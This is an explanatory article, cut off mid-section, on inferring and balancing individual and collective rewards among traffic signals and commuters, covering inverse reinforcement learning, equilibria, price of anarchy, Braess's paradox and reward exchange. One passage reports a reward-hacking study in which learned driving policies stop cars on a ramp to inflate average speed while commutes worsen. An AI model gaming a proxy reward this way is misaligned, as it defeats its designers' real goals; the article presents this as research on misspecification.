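# Inferring and balancing individual and collective rewards in multi-agent systems such as smart cities

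## What is a collective reward, and why infer one?

A collective reward is a score for how well a group of interacting decision-makers is doing as a whole. For example, four neighbouring junctions might each have a signal controller that sets when the lights change. Two are beside a highway ramp and two serve ordinary streets. Every morning a few thousand commuters drive through them, choosing their own routes. A transport authority owns the signals and answers to residents for how traffic flows. Nobody has written down an objective. The controllers run on timings that engineers have adjusted by hand over the years, the commuters have never told anyone what a minute of delay is worth to them, and the authority has a general idea of good traffic but no formula for it.

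Real authorities are often in the same position. *Improving Traffic Signal Management and Operations*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), draws on interviews in which even the best signal agencies had difficulty stating their objectives and keeping to them. FHWA suggests saying simply that drivers want to travel at the speed they like with little effort or, failing that, to be treated fairly and predictably. The agency should therefore avoid stopping drivers and, when it has to stop them, delay them as little as is safe. Neither statement mentions pedestrians or specifies how much waiting on side streets is justified to keep a main road flowing. Practice has improved since the first national report cards. The *2019 Traffic Signal Benchmarking and State of the Practice Report*, based on self-assessments by 144 agencies, gave the country a C+, up from a D+ in 2012, though the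 basis for the grade had changed. It also relays comments that agencies had been ticking off best practices without connecting them to their own goals.

### Agents, rewards and equilibria

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, so the controllers, the commuters and the authority are all agents. An agent's policy assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward function scores each situation and action for one agent, and the agent tries to maximise the long-run total of that score. For a controller, the reward might be minus the number of cars waiting at its junction. For a commuter, it might be minus the minutes spent driving, with an extra penalty for arriving late.

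When several agents act in a shared, changing situation and each receives its own reward, the standard model is a Markov game. With $N$ agents, and in nearly the notation of Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of

$$(S,\; A_1,\dots,A_N,\; P,\; \eta,\; \gamma,\; r_1,\dots,r_N).$$

- $S$ is the set of states. In the city scene, a state could be the queue at each junction together with the current lights.
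- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, for example "keep the light" and "change the light".
- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents.
- $\eta$ gives the probability of each starting state, such as the traffic at seven in the morning.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
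- $r_i$ is the reward function of agent $i$. It can depend on the state and on everyone's actions.

Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the others, and $V_i(s)$ for the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. With one agent, "optimal" simply means that no other policy gives a higher $V$. With several agents the best policy for each depends on what the rest are doing, so an equilibrium has to take the place of an optimum. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, after Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*: a set of policies $\pi^*$ from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Formally,

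$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$.

This is a strict standard for real drivers, because an agent in a Nash equilibrium never takes an inferior action. One missed turn in the data would contradict the model. The quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced, allows for mistakes. Agents choose better actions more often but not always, and each expects the same of the others. In its most common form, agent $i$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

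$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s,a')\big)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect after taking $a$, given how the others behave, and $\beta$ measures how precise the agent is. Suppose a commuter can choose between a route of 20 minutes and one of 22, and cares only about time. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin flip. With $\beta = 0.5$ the commuter takes the faster route about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ about 98%. Since everyone's $Q$ depends on everyone else's probabilities, the equations for all agents have to hold at once. As the errors shrink to nothing, McKelvey and Palfrey show, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium.

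### The three parts of a collective reward structure

A full description of the group's reward, here called the collective reward structure, has three parts: the individual rewards of all agents, the weight each agent gives to the others, and the rule that combines the rewards into a social objective.

For the weight on others, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a simple formula. Each of $n$ agents has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which concerns only itself, and acts on the effective reward

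$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k .$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is the agent's altruism level. At 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it values their average reward as much as its own, and below 0 it gains from their losses. Whoever judges the outcome for the group, here the authority, chooses the rule for combining rewards. The rule could add up the rewards, weight some junctions more heavily, or count only the worst-off junction. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function.

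Two of the four junctions are enough to show that these parts are independent. Junction A is on an ordinary street and has 6 cars waiting. Junction B is beside the ramp. If controller A turns its light green, its queue clears, but the released cars block the ramp and leave 12 cars waiting at B. If it keeps the light red, the 6 cars stay at A and no cars wait at B. Each controller's intrinsic reward is minus the number of cars waiting at its own junction.

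Knowing both intrinsic rewards exactly is not enough to predict what controller A will do, because its choice also depends on its altruism level $\lambda$. Releasing the cars gives it an effective reward of $-12\lambda$, and holding them gives it $-6$, so it holds them only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

Suppose the altruism level is also known and equals 1, so controller A holds its cars. Whether this is good for the city depends on the authority's rule. If every waiting car counts the same, holding is right, since 6 cars wait instead of 12. But if the street at A carries the buses and the authority counts each vehicle there three times, the weighted total of waiting vehicles is 18 if A holds and 12 if it releases, so A's altruism leads to the wrong choice. Nor can we infer how the controllers respond to queues from the authority's rule for weighing them.

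Behaviour alone is also not enough to tell whether a controller gives weight to another's reward. If controller A holds its cars, it may be giving weight to B's reward, or its own reward may include a penalty of more than 6 for changing the light.

### Why rewards are inferred

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives rewards and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. The problem in this form dates from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). The recorded behaviour, called demonstrations, usually consists of sequences of states and the actions taken in them. For example, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes recordings of cars on freeway ramps, from which a learner can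 estimate how a typical driver trades speed against safety when merging. With several agents, the demonstrations contain everyone's actions, and the task is to find a reward function for each agent under which their joint behaviour is an equilibrium.

Researchers on traffic signals mostly write the rewards by hand, which is simpler than inferring them. Their choices vary a great deal. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers in which learning agents control several junctions. About a quarter reward the agents only for short queues. Others use waiting time, delay, throughput, speed, emissions or mixtures of up to six such terms. Only 2 of the 44 count anyone outside a vehicle, and one of those is earlier work by Zhang's group.

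The choice of reward affects how long vehicles wait. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared controllers with different rewards. In light traffic, a reward based on queues and one based on stopped time both gave average waits of about 6.6 seconds per vehicle. In heavy traffic, the average wait was 16 seconds with the queue reward and 26 seconds with the stopped-time reward. Rewards based on average speed around the junction performed best, while rewards for reducing delay from one moment to the next, which seven earlier studies had favoured, were among the worst.

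Average speed is a much worse reward on a highway ramp. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a highway, with a learned policy driving some of them. The true objective included short commutes, but the policy's reward used average speed in their place. Policies with small neural networks merged, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which scored higher. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

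A reward like this is misspecified because it differs from what its designer wants. Designers can still have good reason to choose one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that speed and commute time are correlated as long as people drive in the ordinary way, and that the correlation breaks only when a policy optimises strongly for speed. Pan and colleagues describe other ways a reward can be misspecified. It can contain the right terms with the wrong weights, for instance by penalising hard acceleration, and so emissions, too lightly. It can also cover too small an area. A city that measures speeds only on its highways may end up pushing congestion into local streets, which in the scene above would favour the two junctions by the ramp at the expense of the other two. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight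 sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

People often know an objective without being able to state it. Experienced drivers merge well without being able to say how many seconds they would give up for another metre of distance. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example of a task that is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Arora and Doshi try writing the merging reward by hand, with +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for one that increases the difference. This reward omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each added term needs more tuning. Rewards for traffic signals are also hard to specify. Throughput, emissions and priority for particular lanes conflict, and Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing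 Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding them up with fixed weights often takes extensive trial and error. Yu and colleagues observe that every further agent with its own goals makes rewards harder to specify.

The main practical reason to infer a reward instead of copying people's behaviour is that a reward is more likely to still apply when conditions change. If roadworks close a lane, last month's recordings no longer show how to drive there, but drivers' trade-off between time and safety probably hasn't changed.

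Inferred rewards can also be misspecified. Laidlaw and colleagues count learned rewards among the proxies that can fail once an agent optimises them. The paper on *MA-UITD* (2026), a recent method for inferring the separate rewards of several agents from fixed recordings, explains that demonstrations carry little evidence about situations that never occurred in them, so the estimates for those situations come largely from the method's assumptions. An inferred reward is therefore most trustworthy close to the conditions in which the behaviour was recorded, but a city that wants to change its traffic intends to change those conditions.

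### Why one agent at a time is not enough

One approach is to run ordinary IRL on each commuter separately. Suppose commuters care only about time and have two routes. The main road takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 100 cars on it, while a back street always takes 20 minutes. On a normal morning, 1,000 cars use the main road and 700 use the back street. Both routes then take 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

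An analyst who observes one back-street driver, and knows the main road only from a map, would infer that the driver likes quiet streets, because the driver appears to be giving up 10 minutes. This mistakes the effect of other drivers' congestion for one driver's taste. When a new bus line takes 400 cars off the main road and cuts the trip there to 16 minutes, the analyst predicts that back-street drivers will stay where they are. Instead, they switch until the main road has 1,000 cars again and the 4-minute saving is gone.

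A more careful analyst measures the actual travel times and correctly finds that the driver cares only about time. Some methods split the multi-agent problem into single-agent ones in roughly this way. But if the analyst still treats the traffic as fixed, the forecast will be wrong. With the main road at 16 minutes and the back streets at 20, each of the 700 back-street drivers should switch, but if they all did, the main road would take 23 minutes. An accurate forecast needs both the right reward and a model of how the drivers respond to each other.

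The same holds for traffic signals. Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues gave this reason in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) for learning the rewards of four coordinated signals together. For drivers, *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) argues that reward learning needs an explicit model of how they influence each other. A merging driver may speed up only because they expect the car behind to brake. If the model leaves out that expectation, the driver appears to like danger.

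Some methods for very large groups treat the whole population as a single agent and infer one "societal reward", the average reward across the population, from the movement of the crowd. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) shows that this is valid only if all agents fully cooperate, meaning that each takes that average as its own reward. These methods therefore don't suit commuters, who plainly don't cooperate in this way.

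### Describing, deciding and changing

Inferring rewards describes what agents want. Deciding what the group should want is a separate task, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the authority has recordings of a skilled operator who ran the four junctions by hand, and pedestrians in those recordings always waited a long time. IRL would probably return a reward with a low weight on pedestrians. That may describe the operator accurately, but whether the city should adopt the same weight is a question about whose time matters, and more recordings of the same operator would not help answer it. Villin and Dimitrakakis make the same distinction, arguing that AI systems have to infer people's preferences and also judge whether those preferences are good for others.

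The authority can give the controllers a new reward by replacing their software. It cannot replace commuters' rewards, but it can change their incentives, for example with a toll or a bus lane. The rules that turn actions into payoffs are thus distinct from the preferences of the people subject to them. *DIML* (2026) infers these shared rules from behaviour, whereas multi-agent IRL infers each agent's private reward in a fixed game.

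To choose a toll well, the authority must have a reasonably accurate description of the commuters, decide what it is aiming for, and predict the new equilibrium, which is easy to get wrong, as in the bus line example. The effort is worthwhile only if the agents, left to themselves, end up well short of the best result the group could reach. The usual measure of that shortfall is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when everyone acts selfishly divided by the lowest achievable total cost.

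## How far apart are individual and collective objectives?

Suppose two roads lead into a town. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so 30 minutes if half use it and 60 if all do. Switching from A to B never makes a driver's trip longer, so selfish drivers all end up on B and take 60 minutes. If they split evenly, drivers on A would still take 60 minutes but drivers on B would take 30, for an average of 45. No other split gives a lower average, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, trace the example to the economist Pigou in 1920.

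The selfish outcome is worse because each driver counts only their own time. When a share $x$ of the drivers is on road B, one more driver there spends $60x$ minutes on the trip and also slows everyone else, which adds another $60x$ minutes in total. The trip therefore adds $120x$ minutes to the group's total travel time, which is more than the 60 minutes a trip on road A would add once over half the drivers are on B. In general, if a road takes $\ell(x)$ minutes when it carries traffic $x$, one more driver spends $\ell(x)$ minutes on it but adds $\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$ minutes to the group's total. Congestion tolls are meant to charge drivers for $x\,\ell'(x)$, the delay they cause others.

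The gap is often smaller than in this example. When the commuters described earlier choose for themselves between a main road and a back street, 1,000 cars take the main road and every trip takes 20 minutes. The best split puts only 500 cars on the main road, where each takes 15 minutes, and the price of anarchy is about 1.08.

### How large the price of anarchy can get

If the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, 4/3 is the worst possible value. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved this for networks of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations. Their own proof is long, but a later argument takes only a few lines. Let road $e$ take $\ell_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ minutes. Let $f_e$ be its traffic at equilibrium and $g_e$ its traffic in any other pattern that serves the same trips, and write $C(f)$ and $C(g)$ for the total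 travel times. If we freeze travel times at their equilibrium values, every driver is already on a fastest route, so moving to the other pattern cannot lower the total:

$$C(f) = \sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e) \;\le\; \sum_e g_e\,\ell_e(f_e) = C(g) + \sum_e a_e\, g_e (f_e - g_e).$$

The product $g_e(f_e - g_e)$ is at most $f_e^2/4$, with equality when $g_e = f_e/2$. The last sum is therefore at most a quarter of $C(f)$, and rearranging gives $C(f) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,C(g)$. The two-road example reaches this bound because the best split halves the traffic on road B.

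The gap can be larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. The formula that transport planners normally use makes delay grow with the fourth power of traffic. If road B took 60 minutes times the fourth power of its share of drivers, selfish drivers would still all use it and take 60 minutes, while the best split would average about 28 minutes. The ratio is then about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power rises. Roughgarden and Tardos found a different guarantee that holds whenever delay is a continuous function of traffic and never falls as traffic grows. Under those conditions, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than an ideal planner would need to route twice as many drivers.

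### When a new road makes everyone slower

Adding a road can lengthen every trip. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of a paper Braess published in 1968, gives an example that works as follows with 6,000 cars. Two routes lead from start to finish. Each has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes per thousand cars on it, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per thousand cars. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. The cars split evenly between the routes, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

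The city then builds a link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The link takes 10 minutes to drive, plus one minute for every thousand cars on it. The first driver to use the link and both narrow roads needs only 70 minutes, so others follow until each of the three routes has 2,000 cars. Each narrow road then carries 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, and all three routes take 92 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, although everyone would save 9 minutes if the link closed.

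This result, known as Braess's paradox, depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 cars, everyone uses the link and the trip falls from 61 minutes to 52. With 20,000 cars, nobody uses it. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a more extreme version, in which adding a link that takes no time to cross raises everyone's travel time by a third, the most that linear delays allow.

How often a new road could cause Braess' paradox depends on the street plan. In *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, Lu and Miller (2026) counted the possible added roads that could cause it on rectangular grids where all streets are alike and all traffic runs from one corner to the opposite one. On square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks, no added road can. On grids up to 100 blocks long and wide, the share of possible roads that can peaks at about 4%, on grids about twice as long as they are wide. Even these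 roads do harm only when travel times are unfavourable. Earlier work found that the paradox is very likely in random networks, so the regular layout makes a large difference. Real cities, however, have many origins and destinations and different kinds of streets.

### Light and heavy traffic

A high price of anarchy also needs the wrong amount of traffic. Suppose the number of drivers in the two-road example varies. If the original number counts as 1 and road B takes 60 minutes times the traffic on it, the results are:

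| Traffic | Average at equilibrium (minutes) | Best possible average (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60 | 52.5 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 60 | 58.5 | 1.03 |

In light traffic everyone takes road B, which is also best for the group. In heavy traffic most drivers are on road A, whether they choose their own routes or are assigned the routes that are best for the group. The ratio peaks exactly when drivers are about to start using road A. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) shows that with linear delays and a single origin and destination, the maximum always lies at a traffic level where the set of fastest routes changes.

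Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic on any network whose delay functions are polynomials, including the formula planners usually use. They also construct an exception with three parallel roads, two of which have delays that keep fluctuating around a power of the traffic, however small or large the traffic gets. The price of anarchy then keeps swinging between two values above 1. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this. In a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, they found a ratio of exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, and about 1.005 at the median load of 360,000.

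In the table, selfish driving wastes the same total number of minutes at traffic levels 1, 2 and 10. The ratio falls toward 1 only because this waste becomes a smaller share of a growing total travel time, so a ratio near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that little time is wasted.

*Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in studies of real networks. As demand grows, the price of anarchy rises and falls with several sharp spikes, stays far below the theoretical maximum and returns to 1 under heavy congestion. Researchers have also estimated it from traffic data in Massachusetts.

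All of these figures assume that drivers always take the fastest route. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, ask what happens if drivers accept a slightly slower one. For example, a trip could have ten stages, each a copy of the two-road example at a tenth of the length, so that road A takes 6 minutes and road B takes 6 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers take B in every stage and need 60 minutes. If a navigation app instead sends each driver along A in one stage and spreads these detours evenly, B carries 90% of the traffic in every stage and takes 5.4 minutes, so each trip takes 54.6 minutes. A driver who ignored the app and always took B would need 54.0 minutes. Each driver therefore accepts a route about 1% slower than the fastest, and the trip takes 9% less time than the original 60 minutes.

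Tolerance can also make traffic worse. Cheng and Jiang prove that, with linear delays, if drivers accept routes up to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ slower than the fastest, total travel time can change by a fraction of roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in either direction. A 1% tolerance can therefore change total travel time by about 10%, which is larger than many of the gaps measured by the price of anarchy.

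### Who bears the cost

The price of anarchy compares totals, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the two-road example, under the even split, the drivers on A still take 60 minutes and the drivers on B get all of the savings. Braess raised this problem in a footnote, asking whether one can require someone to accept a long drive to lower the average. He avoids it by defining an optimal pattern as one that minimises the longest trip rather than the average.

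*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* reports, citing earlier work, that optimal routing in real networks may make some people spend nearly twice as long as others on the same trip, which is close to the two-to-one difference in our example. The 2021 paper therefore minimises total travel time subject to a cap on that ratio. With a cap of 1.5, the best pattern for our two roads puts two thirds of the drivers on B, where they take 40 minutes. In this example, the cap makes the routing considerably fairer and raises the average travel time only from 45 minutes to just under 47.

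People also value their time differently. *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy* (2018) models drivers with different incomes and finds that when everyone has the same choice of routes, tolls always increase inequality, even if they remove all the inefficiency.

### Social dilemmas

The size of the loss also doesn't show how hard it is to avoid. When everyone is on road B, a driver who moves to A loses nothing, since both roads take 60 minutes. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves a general version of this for games with a finite number of agents. In any game that reaches the highest price of anarchy for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimum. Very little would be needed to get the first drivers to move. But once half of them are on A, each could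 save almost 30 minutes by going back, and a planner who wants to keep the even split has to overcome that incentive.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a way to measure the strength of such temptations. It applies to social dilemmas, in which what is best for each agent conflicts with what is best for all. In a later paper, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended it to Markov games. They sort policies into cooperative ones, $\pi_c$, and defecting ones, $\pi_d$. Let $R_i$ now stand for the total reward that agent $i$ collects over a whole episode of the game, before any sharing, and $U$ for the sum of these totals over all agents. A Markov social dilemma satisfies three conditions for every agent $i$:

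1. The group does better if the agent cooperates, whatever the others do: $U(\pi_c, \pi_{-i}) > U(\pi_d, \pi_{-i})$.
2. For at least one combination of the others' policies, the agent itself does better by defecting: $R_i(\pi_d, \pi_{-i}) > R_i(\pi_c, \pi_{-i})$.
3. The agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting: $R_i(\pi_c, \dots, \pi_c) > R_i(\pi_d, \dots, \pi_d)$.

The two signal controllers from the earlier example fail the third condition. In a true dilemma everyone would gain from an agreement, but when controller A holds its 6 cars, only B gains. A is worse off, even though fewer cars wait overall.

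The agreement that Willis and colleagues study is reward exchange. Before the game starts, each of the $n$ agents commits to keeping a fraction $s$ of its reward and dividing the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then receives

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

Agents are fully selfish when $s = 1$. When $s = 1/n$, each agent receives an equal share of the total, called a team reward. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest $s$ at which cooperating is still the best choice for every agent, so it lies between $1/n$ and 1. A high value means a little sharing is enough to make cooperation the best choice. The formula has the same form as the one for altruism levels, with $\lambda = (1-s)/s$, but here the agents hand over rewards and need not care about each other.

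A public goods game shows how this works. Four players have $1 each and can put it into a common fund. The fund doubles every contribution and pays the result out equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player. A selfish player loses 50 cents by contributing and keeps the dollar. If all four do so, each ends up with $1, although each would have $2 if all contributed. With reward exchange, contributing changes a player's final reward by

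$$-0.5\,s + 0.5\,(1-s) = 0.5 - s ,$$

so it pays once $s$ falls below 0.5. For a multiplier $k$ and $n$ players, the threshold is $k/n$.

The same game shows how the two measures differ. With four players, the price of anarchy, which is the best total divided by the total at equilibrium, is 2. With 1,000 players and the same multiplier it is still 2, but the self-interest level drops from 0.5 to 0.002. With four players and a multiplier of 3, the loss from selfishness is larger, but the self-interest level rises to 0.75, so less sharing is needed.

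The same difficulty arises with many drivers. For 1,000 drivers to keep to the even split on our two roads, each would have to give away about 99.9% of their reward, even though the price of anarchy is only 4/3. Equal sharing with everyone is therefore poorly suited to a city. The 2023 paper also considers agreements that let each player transfer different amounts to different players. In some games, the sharing required under these agreements does not grow with the number of players.

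### Measuring the self-interest level in simulations

A game with thousands of steps has too many policies to list and compare, so Willis and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated multi-agent environments.

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples. Apples regrow faster in patches where more remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.
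- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a river is clean enough. Cleaning the river takes time away from picking.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, a green one 2 points split among all five, and a blue one 3 points split among the other four. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

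Each agent learned its own policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training began with one selfish agent and added other selfish agents one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but with five or more the harvest collapsed, because each agent bore too little of the harm its overpicking caused. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered $s$ in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. The test is deliberately hard because the agents start with selfish habits. If they still learn to cooperate at a given $s$, cooperation is probably the only outcome that learning leads to at that $s$.

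They repeated everything with five random seeds. They took the self-interest level to be the largest $s$ at which the average total reward was not statistically worse than the highest average across all $s$.

In Commons Harvest, the average total was 295 apples at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$, so the self-interest level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, an agent values its own apple two and a half times as much as another agent's. In Clean Up, the average was 4,173 at $s = 0.29$ and 4,613 at $s = 0.25$, which gives a level between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain because the difference between the two averages had a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers counted anything below 0.1 as a real difference. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest.

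The method also compares agents with the best result that learning achieved, which may be worse than the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward still picked fewer apples than one agent alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn separately.

Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward in Externality Mushrooms, even though the game appears to be a dilemma. To find out why, the researchers mixed cooperating and defecting agents in every proportion. The total was highest when one agent defected, which violates the first condition for a dilemma. They also found that green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating them makes more of them grow and the agent benefits later when others eat those. Agents that started training in the full group of five missed this delayed benefit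 and ate almost only red mushrooms. They did poorly because they failed to learn what was in their own interest, although the result looked like selfishness. The same mixing test confirmed that the other two games are dilemmas.

As a final check, Willis and colleagues trained new groups in those two games, starting from agents that had only played alone. Fully selfish agents did not learn to cooperate. Agents with a team reward did, as did agents at the self-interest level, which earned the most in both games. The researchers suggest that a team reward makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed, so some agents become idle. Groups with an $s$ slightly above the measured level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The self-interest level is therefore a cautious estimate, because it measures how much sharing is needed to get agents out of selfish habits, and agents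 without such habits can cooperate with less sharing.

Like the price of anarchy, the self-interest level uses an unweighted total and does not specify how the gains are divided. In one run of Clean Up, where no apples grow unless the water is clean, an agent learned to clean the river full time, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples. If the six others picked equally and $s$ was 0.25, the cleaner would receive about 14% less than each of them.

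Reward exchange also requires that agents can transfer their rewards to each other. Willis and colleagues suggest it for fishing nations, which could share their profits. Drivers cannot transfer the minutes they save, so they would have to exchange money instead, and the planner would first need to know how much a minute is worth to each driver.

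## How are the rewards of many agents inferred from their behaviour?

To infer rewards from behaviour, an analyst assumes a rule by which rewards lead to actions, then looks for rewards that would produce the recorded actions under that rule. The inferred rewards depend heavily on the rule. For example, suppose commuters choose a 20-minute route over a 22-minute one about 73% of the time. If they follow the quantal response rule with $\beta = 1$, odds of 73 to 27 mean that the faster route is worth $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1 unit of reward, more than the slower one, so a minute is worth half a unit. In a Nash equilibrium, however, nobody takes an inferior route. Identical commuters who use both routes must be indifferent between them, so under that rule the analyst would conclude from the same data that they don't care about time at all.

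With several agents, the rule also has to describe how they respond to each other. The methods below differ mainly in how they describe these responses.

### Four traffic signals and a linear program

Natarajan and colleagues introduced multi-agent IRL with a simulation of four junctions, two of them near a highway. They assume a central controller chooses the actions of all four signals to maximise a weighted sum of the signals' rewards. An observer, who can see what each signal does but not the controller, must infer each signal's reward and, from these, the controller's objective.

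Each signal can give green to north–south traffic, to east–west traffic, or to one of two pairs of left turns. For each of these four options, the density of waiting cars is low, medium or high, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states per signal. Cars appear at random places and take the shortest route to a random destination, so drivers in this simulation never react to congestion.

The method works with the average reward per step, $\rho$, instead of a discounted total. Let $\theta(s) = r(s) - \rho$ be the amount by which the reward in state $s$ exceeds the average. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and $P_*$ the same matrix for the observed action. The long-run values of the states, collected in a vector $v$, satisfy $v = \theta + P_* v$, so $v = (I - P_*)^{-1}\theta$. The observed action is optimal if no other action leads to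 more valuable states on average:

$$(P_* - P_a)(I - P_*)^{-1}\,\theta \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

For the central controller, $\theta$ is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \theta_i$ over the signals. (Strictly, $I - P_*$ has no inverse, because each row of $P_*$ sums to 1. Natarajan and colleagues get around this by multiplying $P_*$ by a number slightly below 1.)

Many rewards satisfy these constraints. Suppose a signal has only two states, a short queue and a long one. Green leads to a short queue 90% of the time and red 20% of the time, whatever the queue was before. If the signal always chooses green, the constraint becomes $0.7\,(\theta_{\text{short}} - \theta_{\text{long}}) \ge 0$. The recording therefore shows only that a short queue is at least as good as a long one, and even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the constraint.

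To choose among the rewards that pass, the method maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty for large rewards. It also sets an upper limit on the size of the rewards. With suitable penalties this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the two-state example, a small penalty gives the largest rewards that the limit allows and a large one gives zero, so the analyst's settings determine the size of the inferred reward. Penalising the sum of absolute rewards gives a reward that is zero in most states, while penalising the sum of squares spreads small rewards over nearly all of them.

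Two simplifications limit what the study shows about collective rewards. Natarajan and colleagues motivate the method by the greater importance of signals near the highway, but they give all four signals equal weight. They leave inferring the weights to future work, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown rewards would make the problem non-convex. The four signals also have about 43 million joint states, too many for one linear program, so the researchers infer each signal's rewards separately, with its own linear program, and combine them only afterwards in the central controller.

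The demonstrations came from a hand-coded expert, a list of rules that each signal checks in order, such as "if the north–south queue is high, give it green". The linear programs used about 15,000 observations per signal. A learner then used reinforcement learning to maximise the inferred rewards. Its choices matched the expert's in more states as the number of examples grew to 8,000, then in fewer as the number grew further. The number of waiting vehicles grew drastically under the expert, because its fixed priorities let traffic pile up in the directions at the bottom of the list, but stayed nearly constant under the learner, which rotated the green light.

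Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the method finds the correct rewards and improves on the expert. The improvement is useful for traffic control, but it is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are correct. If the expert's behaviour maximised the inferred reward, no learner could do better on that reward. In addition, the expert was a list of rules with no reward function, so there was no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

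### Equilibrium with mistakes

Later studies mostly take their demonstrations from agents trained on known rewards, which lets researchers check the inferred rewards against the known ones. They also drop the central controller, so each agent pursues its own reward and responds to the others.

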